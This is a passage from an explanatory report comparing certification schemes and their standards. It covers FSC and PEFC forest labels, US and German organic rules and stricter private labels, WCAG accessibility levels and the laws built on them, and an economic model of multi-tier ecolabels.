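Timber prices are another reason to expect little from strictness in Sweden. Certified timber sold for up to about 5% more. One large owners' association, Södra, paid an extra 10 kronor per cubic metre for timber with either label and 20 kronor for timber with both. The stricter label therefore earned owners the same premium as the easier one, so if the FSC had raised its bar, its small owners would have had a reason to switch to the easier label. The label-confusion models assume prices like these, though Södra was a timber business that could easily have read both standards.

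### Whole countries

If certification slowed forest loss on a large scale, countries with a larger share of certified forest should lose less forest. Dröge and colleagues tested this with annual data from 2005 to 2019. They compared the share of each country's forest certified under the FSC and PEFC with three satellite-based measures of loss: all loss of tree cover, temporary loss due to forestry, and net change over twenty years. Their models covered 122 countries for the first two measures and 113 for the third, and allowed for income, population, corruption and the size of the farming and forestry sectors.

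They found no sign that either label reduced forest loss, and no advantage for the stricter FSC. In two of the models, certification was associated with slightly more loss. PEFC coverage was associated with more loss overall, and both labels were associated with more temporary loss from forestry. A 10% rise in coverage was associated with a rise in loss of only less than 0.01%. This doesn't mean that labels cause logging, because companies certify forests that they log, and a satellite records a harvest as lost tree cover even if the company replants.

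Taylor and colleagues used satellite data for 2013 to 2023 and also found no less forest loss in countries with more FSC or PEFC certification. Wood Central, a timber trade publication, reports that the study covered 91 countries and that the researchers don't want their result treated as grounds for abandoning certification. Their own findings suggest a reason for caution, because formal protection, such as national parks, showed no link with lower loss either. Yet Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which protected areas prevented 30% of the loss that would otherwise have occurred, and other research that put the reduction at 72%. If a comparison between countries can't detect the effect of parks, it can't be expected to detect the effect of a label.

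The FSC does better in studies that use governments' forest statistics. Damette and Delacote found in 2011 that countries with more FSC certification had less deforestation, but they found no such link for PEFC. In 2025 Boubacar and Sissoko linked the FSC with more forest cover across 70 countries, most clearly in lower-middle-income ones. The FSC features this result in its annual report. But Dröge and colleagues note that the official statistics, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization collects, rely on self-reporting. The statistics also still count an area as forest after clear-cutting if the owner means to keep it as forest. The FSC's advantage in these studies may therefore depend on how governments define a forest.

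Comparisons within countries have mixed results. According to Dröge and colleagues' review, FSC certification was associated with less forest loss in Indonesian villages and in the Brazilian Amazon. In Peru and Cameroon, it reduced loss in only one of the regions studied in each country, by 0.1% and 0.03% respectively. Matched comparisons in Mexico found no effect. In Russia's northern forests, certified and uncertified companies harvested similar amounts and made large clear-cuts about equally often.

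### Animals in FSC forests

A label can also improve a forest in ways that satellite measurements of tree cover don't show. Logging roads in Central Africa let hunters into places they couldn't reach before, and the FSC requires companies to deal with this. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers access to other meat, and send out patrols.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, set up camera traps at 474 places in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired each of seven FSC concessions with a nearby non-FSC concession that had similar terrain and similar distances to roads, rivers and villages. From nearly 1.3 million photos of 55 species, they estimated that cameras in FSC concessions recorded mammals 1.5 times as often as those in non-FSC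 concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kilograms and 3.5 for those between 10 and 30 kilograms. Smaller animals, which hunters target less and which breed faster, showed no difference. The FSC concessions also had fewer signs of hunting.

This is the strongest evidence that FSC certification goes with a real difference in the forest, and the pattern by body size fits with less hunting being the cause. The researchers included every FSC company in the region except one that refused access, so they didn't pick the best performers. But they had no photos from before certification, and companies whose forests already had plenty of wildlife may have found the label easier to earn. Elephants avoid places where people threaten them and can range across several concessions, so some may have moved into FSC forests from neighboring ones. Zwerts and colleagues also can't tell which FSC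 requirements made the difference.

The study also doesn't compare a strict label with a lenient one. It compares forests that have the FSC's label with forests that don't, so it doesn't test what PEFC's rules would have achieved in the same places. PEFC says it now certifies 3.3 million hectares in the Republic of Congo and 0.7 million in Gabon, so someone could run that test.

Results for other wildlife are less consistent. Dröge and colleagues cite a 2024 review that linked FSC certification with more mammals, more tree species and more threatened species, but found no effect on many groups of animals and plants. Recordings of forest sounds in Gabon suggested a similar variety of calling animals in forests with and without the label. *Beyond unit-level certification*, a review of farming and logging landscapes in the tropics, calls direct evidence of biodiversity benefits sparse and treats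 the Central African study as the clear example.

The FSC's best results therefore come from tropical forests, where it has certified little land. Only 13.5 million of its 171.4 million certified hectares, about 8%, are tropical, although forest certification began because of worry about tropical deforestation. Dröge and colleagues attribute the low uptake in the tropics to the high cost of certification and to weak governance.

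## Organic food: a legal minimum with stricter labels above it

The FSC had no way to stop timber companies from starting an easier label. American organic farmers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when dozens of certifiers defined "organic" differently, so they asked Congress to define the word. Since 2002, federal law has barred anyone in the United States from selling food as organic if it falls short of the federal standard. Stricter organic labels are still allowed, and several now exist.

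### How one definition replaced 49

By 1990, 18 states had their own organic programmes, according to the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety, and private certifiers ran others. The industry wanted a single federal standard to replace the state and private ones, according to Kagan and Katzen's 1998 White House memo, *USDA's Proposed Organic Rule*. It had tried to agree on a voluntary national standard in the late 1980s and failed. A trade association then petitioned Congress, which passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990. The Act required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write the federal standard, with advice from a board of farmers, processors, environmentalists, consumer representatives and others.

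The USDA published its first draft of national organic standards in December 1997. Food Online's *USDA Unveils Organic Food Standards* (1997) reported that most organic food manufacturers welcomed the draft because they expected a national definition to bring in mainstream shoppers. Farmers and consumer groups objected that it left open whether organic food could come from genetically engineered crops, be irradiated to kill germs, or be fertilised with sewage sludge. The consumer group Consumers Union pointed out in its comments that the advisory board had already rejected all three.

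The USDA received 275,603 comments, the most in its history, and almost all opposed the three practices. It gave way on all three in May 1998. Organic marketers were already planning a private certification system stricter than the draft, according to Packaging World's *No 'organic' label for some foods*. If the USDA had kept its draft, the United States might have ended up with a lenient official label and a stricter private one.

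In its new proposal, *National Organic Program* (2000), USDA said there was no current scientific evidence that any of the three practices posed unacceptable risks. It banned them anyway, because buyers expected organic food to be free of them and the rule was "a marketing standard". A requirement like this can make a label look stricter to buyers and more credible without reducing any harm.

According to the same document, a single definition was meant to make organic labels clearer to buyers. There were 49 state and private programmes at the time, and certification was optional, so shoppers often couldn't tell whether a product was certified or what certification required. Under the new rule, farms and processors with more than $5,000 a year in organic sales generally had to pass an inspection by a USDA-approved certifier, and they all had to meet the same standard. Farmers could also sell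 across state lines without satisfying several sets of rules. In the label-confusion models, each extra label makes every label less informative, and the law removed that problem for the word "organic".

The rule took full effect in October 2002 (Raszap Skorbiansky, 2025, in the USDA's *Organic Situation Report, 2025 Edition*), and the market has grown a great deal since. Certified land rose from 1.8 million acres in 2000 to 4.9 million in 2021, and organic food sales rose over about two decades from $11 billion to almost $64 billion in 2023 dollars. Organic food reached 6.1% of all US food sales in 2025, according to Organic Grower (2026).

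It is unclear how much of this growth the law caused. The industry was already growing quickly before 2002, and no similar country kept a patchwork of standards for comparison. The single definition probably helped most with large retailers and exporters, who need the same product from many suppliers.

Organic land has grown much less than organic sales. The 4.9 million acres are about 0.6% of US cropland and pasture, though Argus, a private data company, counts certified land differently and gets 1.2%. The total fell by 10.9% between 2019 and 2021, mostly because of a drop in pasture. *U.S. Organic Farm Sales Reach $14.3B Even as Acreage Shrinks 2%* (Good, 2026) reports a further decline of 2% by 2025, although farm sales rose by 28%. *New estimates show the first decline in California's organic share of cropland* (Butterfield and Galt, 2026) estimates that only 4.5% of cropland in California,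 the leading organic state, was organic in 2022. The state's target is 20% by 2045.

Organic price premiums vary widely even though every farm meets the same standard. From 2011 to 2021, organic corn for animal feed sold for 125.5% more than conventional corn, and organic corn for food sold for 32% more. In shops, the premium ranges from under 10% to over 120%, depending on the product.

### The fight over what "organic" allows

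Because organic food had only one legal definition, farmers who wanted a stricter standard and farmers who wanted an easier one had to fight over its wording. Two disputes have lasted longest.

One dispute is about growing without soil. Some greenhouses raise tomatoes or berries in water or containers and feed them dissolved nutrients. Critics argue that organic farming is mainly about caring for soil, and the federal rules do describe fertility in terms of crop rotation, cover crops, manure and tillage. A greenhouse that grows plants in water does none of this. The USDA holds that organic law doesn't require every farm to use soil, and a federal appeals court upheld that reading in 2022. There is also a commercial argument for allowing it, because many people buy organic food to avoid pesticide residues and a soilless greenhouse can meet that demand.

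The other dispute is over how much access to pasture is enough on large livestock farms. The 2000 proposal banned routine confinement and required that cattle and other ruminants have access to pasture, but it allowed temporary confinement in limited circumstances. The Real Organic Project (2024), a group of farmers who stopped arguing within the USDA and started their own label, says in a brochure that some organic dairies confine thousands of cows in the desert West, draining aquifers and concentrating manure. The brochure is campaign material and doesn't show how much organic milk comes from such farms.

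Both disputes involve the problem that labels are supposed to solve. Buyers cannot tell a dairy that grazes its cows all summer from one that does the legal minimum, because both carry the same seal.

### Two stricter American labels

The Real Organic Project certifies only farms that already hold the federal certificate (or Canada's). Crops must grow in soil, farms may not systematically confine livestock, and a farm can't grow the same crop both organically and conventionally. The group reports more than 1,100 member farms in *Certified Organic Farm*. Donors pay for the inspections, so they are free for farms, but the group re-inspects each farm only every five years.

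Regenerative Organic Certified, founded by the research group Rodale Institute and the companies Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's, also requires organic certification first. It adds rules on soil health, animal welfare and workers' pay, and has bronze, silver and gold levels. It excludes soilless growing and large confinement operations, according to Rodale Institute's *Regenerative Organic Certification*.

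The federal row in the table shows the 2021 totals from The Packer's *The USDA's 2025 Organic Survey is Coming Soon*, adjusted by Good's percentage changes.

| Label | Farms | Land |
|---|---|---|
| USDA Organic, within the US, 2025 | About 18,000 | About 4.8 million acres |
| Real Organic Project, 2026 | More than 1,100 | Not published |
| Regenerative Organic Certified, worldwide, 2025 | 438, plus 60,920 smallholders | 19.9 million acres |

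The Real Organic Project therefore covers about 6% as many farms as the federal label. The regenerative label's acres are worldwide and very unevenly spread, though the label seems to cover four times as much land as the whole US organic sector. The Regenerative Organic Alliance (2023) counted 879,400 acres under its label in 2023. Two years later the label covered nearly 20 million acres, although the number of certified farms, excluding smallholders, had only about tripled.

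About half of that total comes from land that supplies beef for hot dogs. In March 2025 the meat company Applegate moved all the beef in its organic hot dogs to the label, a change that covered nearly 10 million acres, according to the Regenerative Organic Alliance's *Regenerative Organic Agriculture Approaches 20 Million Acres* (2025). Compassion in World Farming's *Applegate's regenerative transition* (2025) reports that the certification is at bronze, the lowest level. Much of the land is in Australia and Uruguay, where large grass-fed ranches needed fewer changes than American ones, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Applegate Bets on Regenerative Beef*. Applegate's *Only the best beef for everyone* says these ranches "have been using regenerative practices for decades".

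Most of the ten million acres probably didn't change much to qualify, so the label mainly selected land that was already close to the standard. Dr. Bronner's, by contrast, has worked with more than 18,000 small farmers to convert just 52,000 acres. Those acres are a tiny share of the total but may represent more change. Comparisons of labels by area need to account for dry grazing land, which also makes up 97% of Australia's 131 million organic acres.

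The Real Organic Project has the same problem by design. To check eligibility, it asks farmers whether they already grow in soil and avoid confining animals, and it tells those who can't answer yes to contact the group before applying.

Sales of the regenerative label are growing from a low base. The number of people buying it rose by 22% in 2025, against 6.6% for USDA Organic, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Regenerative Organic Certified emerges as one of food's fastest-growing labels* (2026). The alliance reported in September 2025 that retail sales were up by $20 million, but gave growth rates of both 24% and 45% without explaining the difference. Those rates imply total sales of about $105 million and $65 million respectively. Sales of all organic products in the US came to $76.6 billion that year, at least 700 times as much.

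None of this shows what shoppers will pay for stricter rules. Applegate found that a regenerative claim on the package raised the share of hot dog buyers who would consider the product by at least seven percentage points, but this was the company's own research, and it measured intentions rather than purchases. In an earlier trial of a regenerative hot dog, under a different certificate, the beef cost about five times as much as Applegate's usual grass-fed beef.

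The law protects only the word "organic", so a label with weaker standards can still use another word. Raszap Skorbiansky notes that the USDA doesn't regulate "regenerative", and that some regenerative labels don't require organic certification or include all of its rules. The alliance says it founded its label partly to protect the meaning of "regenerative". Sellers can now offer food with a lenient green label alongside organic food, much as timber companies offered a lenient label of their own alongside the FSC's.

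### Germany, where most organic land meets a stricter standard

The European Union also sets a legal minimum, and its current rules, Regulation 2018/848, are stricter than the American ones on soil. With a few exceptions, such as sprouted seeds, crops must grow in living soil connected to the ground beneath. Private associations set stricter standards. In Germany, for example, Bioland, Naturland and Demeter require the whole farm to be organic, while the EU lets farmers convert only part of it. Demeter also requires biodynamic methods, a spiritual approach to farming from the 1920s.

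The table shows who farmed under which rules at the end of 2025. Its data come from *Branchenreport 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Germany's organic industry federation, BÖLW, and the names of the associations come from *Branchenreport 2025* (2025).

| Rules | Farms | Hectares | Share of organic land |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU minimum only | 19,139 | 669,062 | 35% |
| Bioland | 7,648 | 522,804 | 27% |
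| Naturland | 4,913 | 364,656 | 19% |
| Demeter | 1,599 | 113,411 | 6% |
| Six smaller associations | 2,286 | 264,417 | 14% |

About two-thirds of German organic land meets a stricter standard than the law requires. Organic land is 11.7% of all German farmland, so farms in the associations that set these stricter standards hold about 7.7% of the country's farmland. That is more than ten times the share that all organic farming has in the United States, so a strict label isn't always a niche. Association farms are also larger on average, at 77 hectares, than farms that meet only the EU minimum, at 35 hectares.

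Market access seems to be a large part of the explanation. Frühschütz (2026) describes German retailers competing for association-grade supplies and reports a warning that retailers and processors would rather buy basic organic ingredients from eastern Europe. A German farmer with only the EU certificate has to match eastern European prices, while one with an association certificate has a product that retailers find harder to replace. In late 2022 Bioland, Naturland and Gäa, a smaller association, agreed to treat one another's goods as equivalent in principle, which saves farmers from paying for several certificates. This works only because their rules are fairly similar. Demeter, whose rules are the most distinctive, has a much smaller share.

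BÖLW's figures cover farms and hectares but not prices, so they can't show whether association farmers earn more per tonne or only find it easier to sell. The level of the bar alone can't explain the gap with the United States. European governments also pay farmers to convert and to stay organic, and Germany has a target of 30% organic land by 2030. The US government announced a $300 million transition programme in 2022, after the acreage had started to fall.

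### Did large firms dilute the standard?

Howard recounts that when the federal rule arrived, many researchers and organic activists predicted it would draw large companies into a fast-growing and profitable business. Jaffee and Howard (2010) argue in *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* that large firms used their part in standard-setting to protect their profits and their usual ways of producing and trading. On this view, when there is a single legal standard, a company that dislikes a rule can try to weaken it there instead of starting a rival label. Small farmers can't leave for a stricter standard without giving up the word "organic", which shoppers know.

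Supporters of the legal minimum reply that a standard most farms could meet with effort has brought in many more of them than a purist one would have. A dairy with thousands of cows still makes a difference when it stops using synthetic pesticides on its feed crops and antibiotics on its herd, even if people object to its barns. Applegate similarly argues that big companies have to take part for the benefits to grow.

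The early history doesn't fit the dilution charge well, because the 1997 draft was the weakest version and public pressure made it stricter. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Small family farms drive U.S. organic acreage* also reports that family farms with modest sales hold much of the land. But land is a poor measure of who dominates the market, because a farm that confines its animals needs less of it. Milk, eggs and chickens are now the three top-selling organic products, and egg sales rose by 47% between 2021 and 2025, though higher prices may account for some of the rise. Butterfield and Galt find that animal production has grown faster than cropland in California, especially since 2014. Critics say the rules are weakest for this kind of farming, so its growth is at least consistent with their charge.

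The land figures support only part of the reply. The federal label covers about 16 times as many farms as the Real Organic Project, so each of that group's farms would have to change 16 times as much to match the federal total, and many of them hardly had to change at all. The moderate label therefore almost certainly produced more total improvement. But it covers only 0.6% of American farmland, a share that has shrunk since 2019. Germany has a stricter legal minimum, and most of its organic farmland meets a stricter standard still. The comparison shows that a moderate bar isn't enough to convert much land and that a stricter one needn't prevent it. But German farmers get more public money, so it doesn't prove that a tougher American rule would have brought in as many farmers.

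No study has collected the information needed to settle the matter. Researchers would need to know how many farms would have stayed out of the organic program if the USDA had banned soil-less growing and tightened the pasture rules, and how many pasture farms left because they couldn't compete with cheaper milk under the same seal. They would also need records of how farms worked before certification, which the USDA's acreage surveys and the private labels' membership counts don't include. Without those records, a hectare that a farmer spent years converting counts the same as a hectare of Australian grassland that needed only an inspection.

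## Web accessibility: three levels, and laws that require the middle one

American farmers can ignore the federal organic standard and sell ordinary food, but organisations covered by web accessibility laws must make their websites work for disabled people. Under most of these laws, the test is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which also sets technical standards for the web.

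WCAG is a list of "success criteria", each of which a page either meets or fails. According to W3C's *Understanding Conformance* (2007), a criterion can be included only if software, human testers or both can determine with high confidence whether a page meets it. Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA, and a page meets AA only if it meets every A and AA criterion. Conformance applies to whole pages and whole processes, so if an online shop's checkout fails, none of the pages leading up to it conform either.

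WCAG has tiered levels, but W3C doesn't award labels for meeting them. A site's owner can claim a level without an audit, or meet one without claiming it. Meeting a level therefore brings a site little that customers would notice.

### One problem at three levels

Colour shows how the levels differ. The requirements in the table come from *Color Contrast Accessibility Best Practices*.

| Level | Criterion | Requirement |
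|---|---|---|
| A | Use of Color | Colour must not be the only visual sign of anything, so a form can't mark missing answers just by turning them red |
| AA | Contrast (Minimum) | A contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between text and background, or 3:1 for large text |
| AAA | Contrast (Enhanced) | At least 7:1, or 4.5:1 for large text |

To get the ratio, a tester adds 0.05 to the brightness of each colour, then divides the lighter colour's total by the darker one's. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so black text on white scores 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1. Screens display greys on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Grey text at 118 on a white page scores 4.54 and passes AA. At 119 it scores 4.48 and fails, because W3C doesn't allow rounding. To pass AAA, the grey has to be 89 or lower.

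W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains the required contrast ratios between text and background. Earlier technical standards recommended at least 3:1 for people with standard vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at around age 80, must stand at 20 feet to read what others read at 40. They lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5, so they need 4.5:1, the AA minimum. People with 20/80 vision need about 7:1, the AAA minimum, and those with worse sight usually have software that raises the contrast. For contrast, the choice between AA and AAA decides whether people with eyesight between 20/40 and 20/80 can read a page without help.

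### How W3C sorted the criteria

The working group that assigned each criterion to a level considered five main factors. Two were about disabled users, namely whether failing the criterion makes content unusable even with assistive technology, such as software that reads a page aloud, and whether users have a way around the problem. The other three were about the people who build sites. They were whether every kind of site and content could meet the criterion, whether a builder could learn the necessary skills in a week or less, and whether the criterion would restrict how a page looks or works.

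W3C never published a rule for turning these five answers into a level, as Lionel Wolberger of the accessibility company UserWay pointed out on a W3C mailing list. A criterion can therefore be at AAA because few people need it or because it is hard for builders to meet. Sign-language interpretation of recorded video, for example, is an AAA criterion. It is expensive, but it helps deaf people who read captions only as a second language.

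The first version of WCAG gave each item a priority from 1 to 3 based on its effect on accessibility. W3C dropped the priorities because they made the lowest-ranked items seem less important, and the working group had come to believe that every criterion was essential for some people (W3C, 2006).

The same 2006 draft made the top level easier to reach by requiring a page to meet only some of that level's criteria, because not all of them suit every kind of content. By December 2007 the draft required all of them, and W3C added a warning against requiring AAA for whole sites as a general policy, since some content cannot meet every criterion. Toronto Metropolitan University's *About WCAG* gives the example of an advanced biomechanics book. AAA calls for text at a lower secondary reading level, and simplifying the book that far would make it useless to its readers.

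### How AA became the legal bar

Nearly every accessibility law cites Level AA, according to Disability World's *Conformance level*, including the rules for US federal agencies, the UK's public-sector regulations and Ontario's accessibility act. W3C's three levels gave lawmakers a ready-made compromise. Level A doesn't address some serious barriers, such as pale text, and W3C advises against requiring AAA.

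The European Accessibility Act extends the duty to private companies that sell consumers certain products and services, including online shopping and banking. It took effect on 28 June 2025, and companies that break it face financial and legal penalties (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). The Act doesn't set contrast ratios, but companies can follow EN 301 549, a European technical standard whose web requirements repeat WCAG's A and AA criteria.

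In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act requires the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 AA. The rule took 14 years to write. Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones until 26 April 2027. Four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the dates to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. So no local government has to meet AA under this rule yet, although the Act's older, vaguer duty to serve disabled people still applies.

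The Department of Justice said it had overestimated the staff and technology that governments would have. Universities and school associations had asked for more time, and the Department found that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible pages in bulk. It also feared lawsuits, because private citizens can sue under the Act and recover their legal fees. Disability and accessibility groups replied that even complex teaching software can be accessible if its makers plan for it from the start, and that a delay would penalise the institutions that had prepared. The Department answered that this didn't prove governments could finish in time. Its evidence came largely from letters from the bodies that would have to comply and from their supporters, and it could not quantify the harm the delay would do to disabled people.

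Meeting the middle level is expensive because so many sites start far below it. The Department estimates that compliance will cost $16.9 billion in the first year and $2.0 billion in each later year. It estimates that the one-year delay saves $2.8 billion. About $1.0 billion of the saving comes from paying the first-year bill later, and the rest comes from counting one less year of upkeep in the ten-year period.

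Writing a standard into law also ties the law to one version of it. The American rule refers to the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, although W3C has since published version 2.2 and marked the old text as outdated. The Department also worries that W3C can change the guidance linked from that text at any time, so a city could face a lawsuit over a requirement it had no notice of. During the extra year, the Department will consider proposing changes to what the rule requires, which could include the AA level.

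### How far home pages have moved

The best record of how accessible websites are comes from WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University. WebAIM (2019) ran its checking software, WAVE, on the home pages of the million most popular websites in February 2019 and has repeated the survey every year since. WAVE loads each page as a visitor's browser would and counts errors that are very likely to break an A or AA criterion.

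In 2019, 97.8% of home pages had at least one such error. The figure rose to 98.1% in 2020, fell every year to 94.8% in 2025, and rose to 95.9% in 2026 (Ott, 2026, *This, Still Not for Everyone*). The net improvement over the seven years was less than two percentage points.

The number of errors per page has no clear trend either. The table combines figures from Accesibilidad en la Web, WebAIM (2025), WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) and Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026). Elements are the pieces of a page, such as headings, images and buttons. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

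| Year | Pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

Visitors meet more errors per page than in 2021, but pages have grown by 62% since then, so builders make about a third fewer errors per element. Priority Pixels reports that pages grew by 22.5% in the last year, but that figure matches their growth since 2024. WebAIM distrusts the error rate per element because builders can lower it by adding invisible structural code. A blind visitor is also no better off when a page adds working buttons but has just as many broken ones.

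The share of failing pages is a harsh measure because a single error fails a page. If a builder got 999 of every 1,000 elements right, an error rate about 1/39 of the average, and errors fell at random, a page of the 2026 size would still fail about three times in four. In the 2025 survey, 5.2% of pages had no detected errors, but 23.4% had five or fewer and 33.6% had ten or fewer. WebAIM found that pages with few errors had been getting better while pages with many had been getting worse. The pull-threshold model of seafood labels, in which only producers just below the bar improve, predicts this pattern.

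Six basic kinds of error made up 96% of the failures in 2025. Low-contrast text, which fails Level AA, was on 79.1% of pages. The other five fail Level A: images without a text description, unlabelled form fields, empty links, empty buttons, and pages that don't state their language. Images without descriptions were on 55.5% of pages, so more than half of popular home pages failed even the lowest level.

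These figures understate the problem. Software can detect that an image has a description but can't reliably tell whether the description is accurate. A W3C working group notes that many criteria need human testers, which is hard to arrange for large sites that change constantly. The survey also covers only home pages, and a council's benefit forms or scanned documents could be much worse. WebAIM warns that a page with no detected errors may still fail WCAG, so a clean WAVE result can't support a claim of compliance.

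### Whether the laws made a difference

No published study seems to separate the effect of accessibility laws or lawsuits from the general trend. The most suggestive evidence is WebAIM's breakdown by type of site. In 2025, .gov home pages, which belong to American governments, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 49.8 for .com home pages and 71.2 for shopping sites.

Federal agencies have long had a legal duty to build accessible sites, which may explain part of this gap. But government pages also rarely carry advertising, which is associated with more errors, and they don't sell anything. American government sites had fewer errors than government sites across all countries, which averaged 37.2, though language may be part of the reason, since English pages had fewer errors than most. The American average of nearly 20 errors per page is still far from meeting AA.

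The European Accessibility Act took effect in June 2025, and results in WebAIM's survey of a million sites were worse in February 2026 than in February 2025. This is weak evidence against the Act, because the sites are spread around the world and the Act doesn't apply to many of them. A researcher could compare sites ending in .de or .fr with similar ones outside the EU before and after the Act took effect. WebAIM publishes averages by domain ending, although many European companies use .com.

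The delayed American rule offers a better test. From April 2027 to April 2028, a city of 51,000 people will have to meet AA, but a city of 49,000 won't. Cities just above and just below the population cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so any gap in accessibility that opened between them would be a fair estimate of the rule's effect in its first year. The estimate would be too low if small cities started early, and it wouldn't apply to private companies.

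### Why so few sites aim for AAA

A page must meet every A and AA criterion to meet AAA, so at most 4.1% of popular home pages could have met AAA in 2026, and the true share must be far lower. W3C expected few examples of AAA. To finish WCAG 2.2, it needed evidence of eight implementations that met AA but only two that met AAA, according to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Implementation Report*.

Organisations that care about accessibility generally aim for AA. The UK's Department for Education sets AA as its minimum and notes that some content may not be able to meet all of AAA. Site owners who want to go further can choose to meet the AAA criteria that suit their audience, such as 7:1 contrast on a site for pensioners. W3C encourages owners to report any extra criteria they meet, but there is no name for a site that meets AA and half of AAA.

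Germany's stricter organic labels give farmers access to retailers, but AAA gives a site's owner no comparable benefit. No regulator requires it for a whole site, few customers have heard of it, and W3C, which defined it, advises against making it a general policy. Some sites can't meet all the AAA criteria, however much they spend. If W3C had kept its 2006 plan to require only a portion of them, more sites could have reached AAA, though few might have tried without a reward.

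### What WCAG 3 would change

W3C is drafting a successor and has changed its planned levels during 2026. In March, the draft had three levels, called Bronze, Silver and Gold. All three required every "core requirement", and the higher levels added more extras, according to the consultancy ADA Compliance Pros. W3C's accompanying explainer (2026) described the core set as "somewhat comparable" to today's AA. Bronze would therefore have been about as strict as today's middle level, and no level would have corresponded to Level A.

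The September draft (W3C, 2026) has a single bar for conformance and six tiers for reporting how far a site is below or above it.

| Reporting tier | What a site must meet |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid physical harm | Requirements that prevent physical harm, or unreasonable medical, financial, legal, privacy or security risk |
| 2. Foundational access | Also those whose failure can stop a disabled person from proceeding |
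| 3. Conformance | Also those whose failure can hinder a disabled person, which completes the core set |
| 4. Bronze | Also some supplemental requirements and statements about content |
| 5. Silver | Also a larger number of these |
| 6. Gold | Also statements about the organisation, such as staff training |

W3C hasn't decided how many extras a site would need for Bronze, Silver or Gold. It is also considering an alternative in which sites would earn a score as they work toward conformance and awards for going beyond it.

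The first three tiers rank requirements by how badly a failure can hurt someone, similar to the priorities that W3C dropped in 2006. A council that can't fix everything this year would know to remove flashing images that could trigger seizures before it tidies its headings. But a site in tier 2 could advertise "foundational access" while failing the standard, and W3C's earlier worry that people would treat lower-ranked items as optional still applies.

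Under WCAG 3, the top tiers depend partly on "assertions", which are documented statements that the organisation did something, such as testing its captions with deaf users. Independent testers can't verify such work, according to the March explainer. A Gold site would therefore have met more requirements than a Silver one, but outsiders could check only part of the difference.

WCAG 3 is still years from completion, and W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* says WCAG 2 will remain in use for several years after that. Disability World (2026) points out that no regulator or court can yet give the draft legal force. The working group might recommend that regulators require Silver from organisations above a certain size. Silver would then be mandatory for some organisations, which AAA has never been. AA became the norm because laws named it, yet 95.9% of popular home pages still have detectable failures.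 A law that named Silver would set the target for large organisations, but they would reach it only if regulators or private lawsuits made failure costly.

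## Labels with several levels and bars that rise over time

W3C's draft bronze, silver and gold tiers for websites follow an old idea, that a scheme owner who can't choose between a strict bar and a lenient one can offer both. Firms that find improvement expensive take the basic level, firms that find it cheap aim for the top, and a trade association has less reason to start an easier label. In some industries, levels bring more improvement than any single bar. But a firm that could meet the top level can also settle for the basic one, so the scheme owner usually has to make the top level less strict to keep such firms there.

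### Why a basic level pulls down the top one

In *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019), Fischer and Lyon add levels to their model of low-cost and high-cost firms, in which a label's price falls as more firms earn it. Meeting a standard s costs a firm θs², so doubling the standard quadruples the cost.

This example illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers and the formulas from *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels*, an earlier draft by Fischer and Lyon. Suppose an industry can supply half of all buyers, and 40% of its firms are low-cost (θ = 0.1) while the rest are high-cost (θ = 0.25). If a campaign group offers a single strict bar, low-cost firms will accept one no higher than 8. At that level, a labelled product sells for 6.4 and costs 6.4 to bring up to standard, so low-cost firms just break even, while high-cost firms stay out.

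Now the group adds a basic level at 2, the highest that high-cost firms can afford. Buyers can choose a cheaper labelled product, so the top-level price falls to 5.8 and each firm there loses 0.6. A low-cost firm that dropped to the basic level would sell for 1.0, spend only 0.4 and make a profit of 0.6, so all the low-cost firms would like to move down. To keep them at the top level, the group has to lower it to 6, where they also make a profit of 0.6.

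The general condition for low-cost firms to stay at the top is:

s(top) + s(basic) ≤ (1 − n) / θ

Here θ is the low-cost firms' cost and n is the share of all buyers they can supply (0.2 in the example), so the two levels can add up to at most 8. Each unit the group adds to the basic level lowers the top level by one unit.

The basic level is still worth adding in this industry because it raises average improvement from 3.2 to 3.6. The top 40% of firms each do two units less, but the other 60% each do two units more. The table compares this industry with two others. Each cell gives the bar or bars, then the average improvement across all firms in brackets.

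| Industry | One strict bar | One lenient bar | Two levels | Two rival schemes, both with levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% low-cost; others' costs 2.5 times as high | 8 (3.2) | 2 (2.0) | 6 and 2 (3.6) | 4 and 1 (2.2) |
| 60% low-cost; others' costs 2.5 times as high | 7 (4.2) | 2 (2.0) | 5 and 2 (3.8) | 3.5 and 1 (2.5) |
| 40% low-cost; others' costs 1.1 times as high | 8 (3.2) | 4.5 (4.5) | At most 4.0 | 4 and 2.3 (3.0) |

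Two levels beat a single strict bar only when high-cost firms outnumber low-cost ones, because otherwise more firms move down than up. They beat a single lenient bar only when the cost gap between firms is wide enough to leave room between the levels. In the third industry, if the basic level were 4.5, low-cost firms would be willing to do only 3.5 to earn the top level. The top level can't be lower than the basic one, so a single bar that everyone meets is better.

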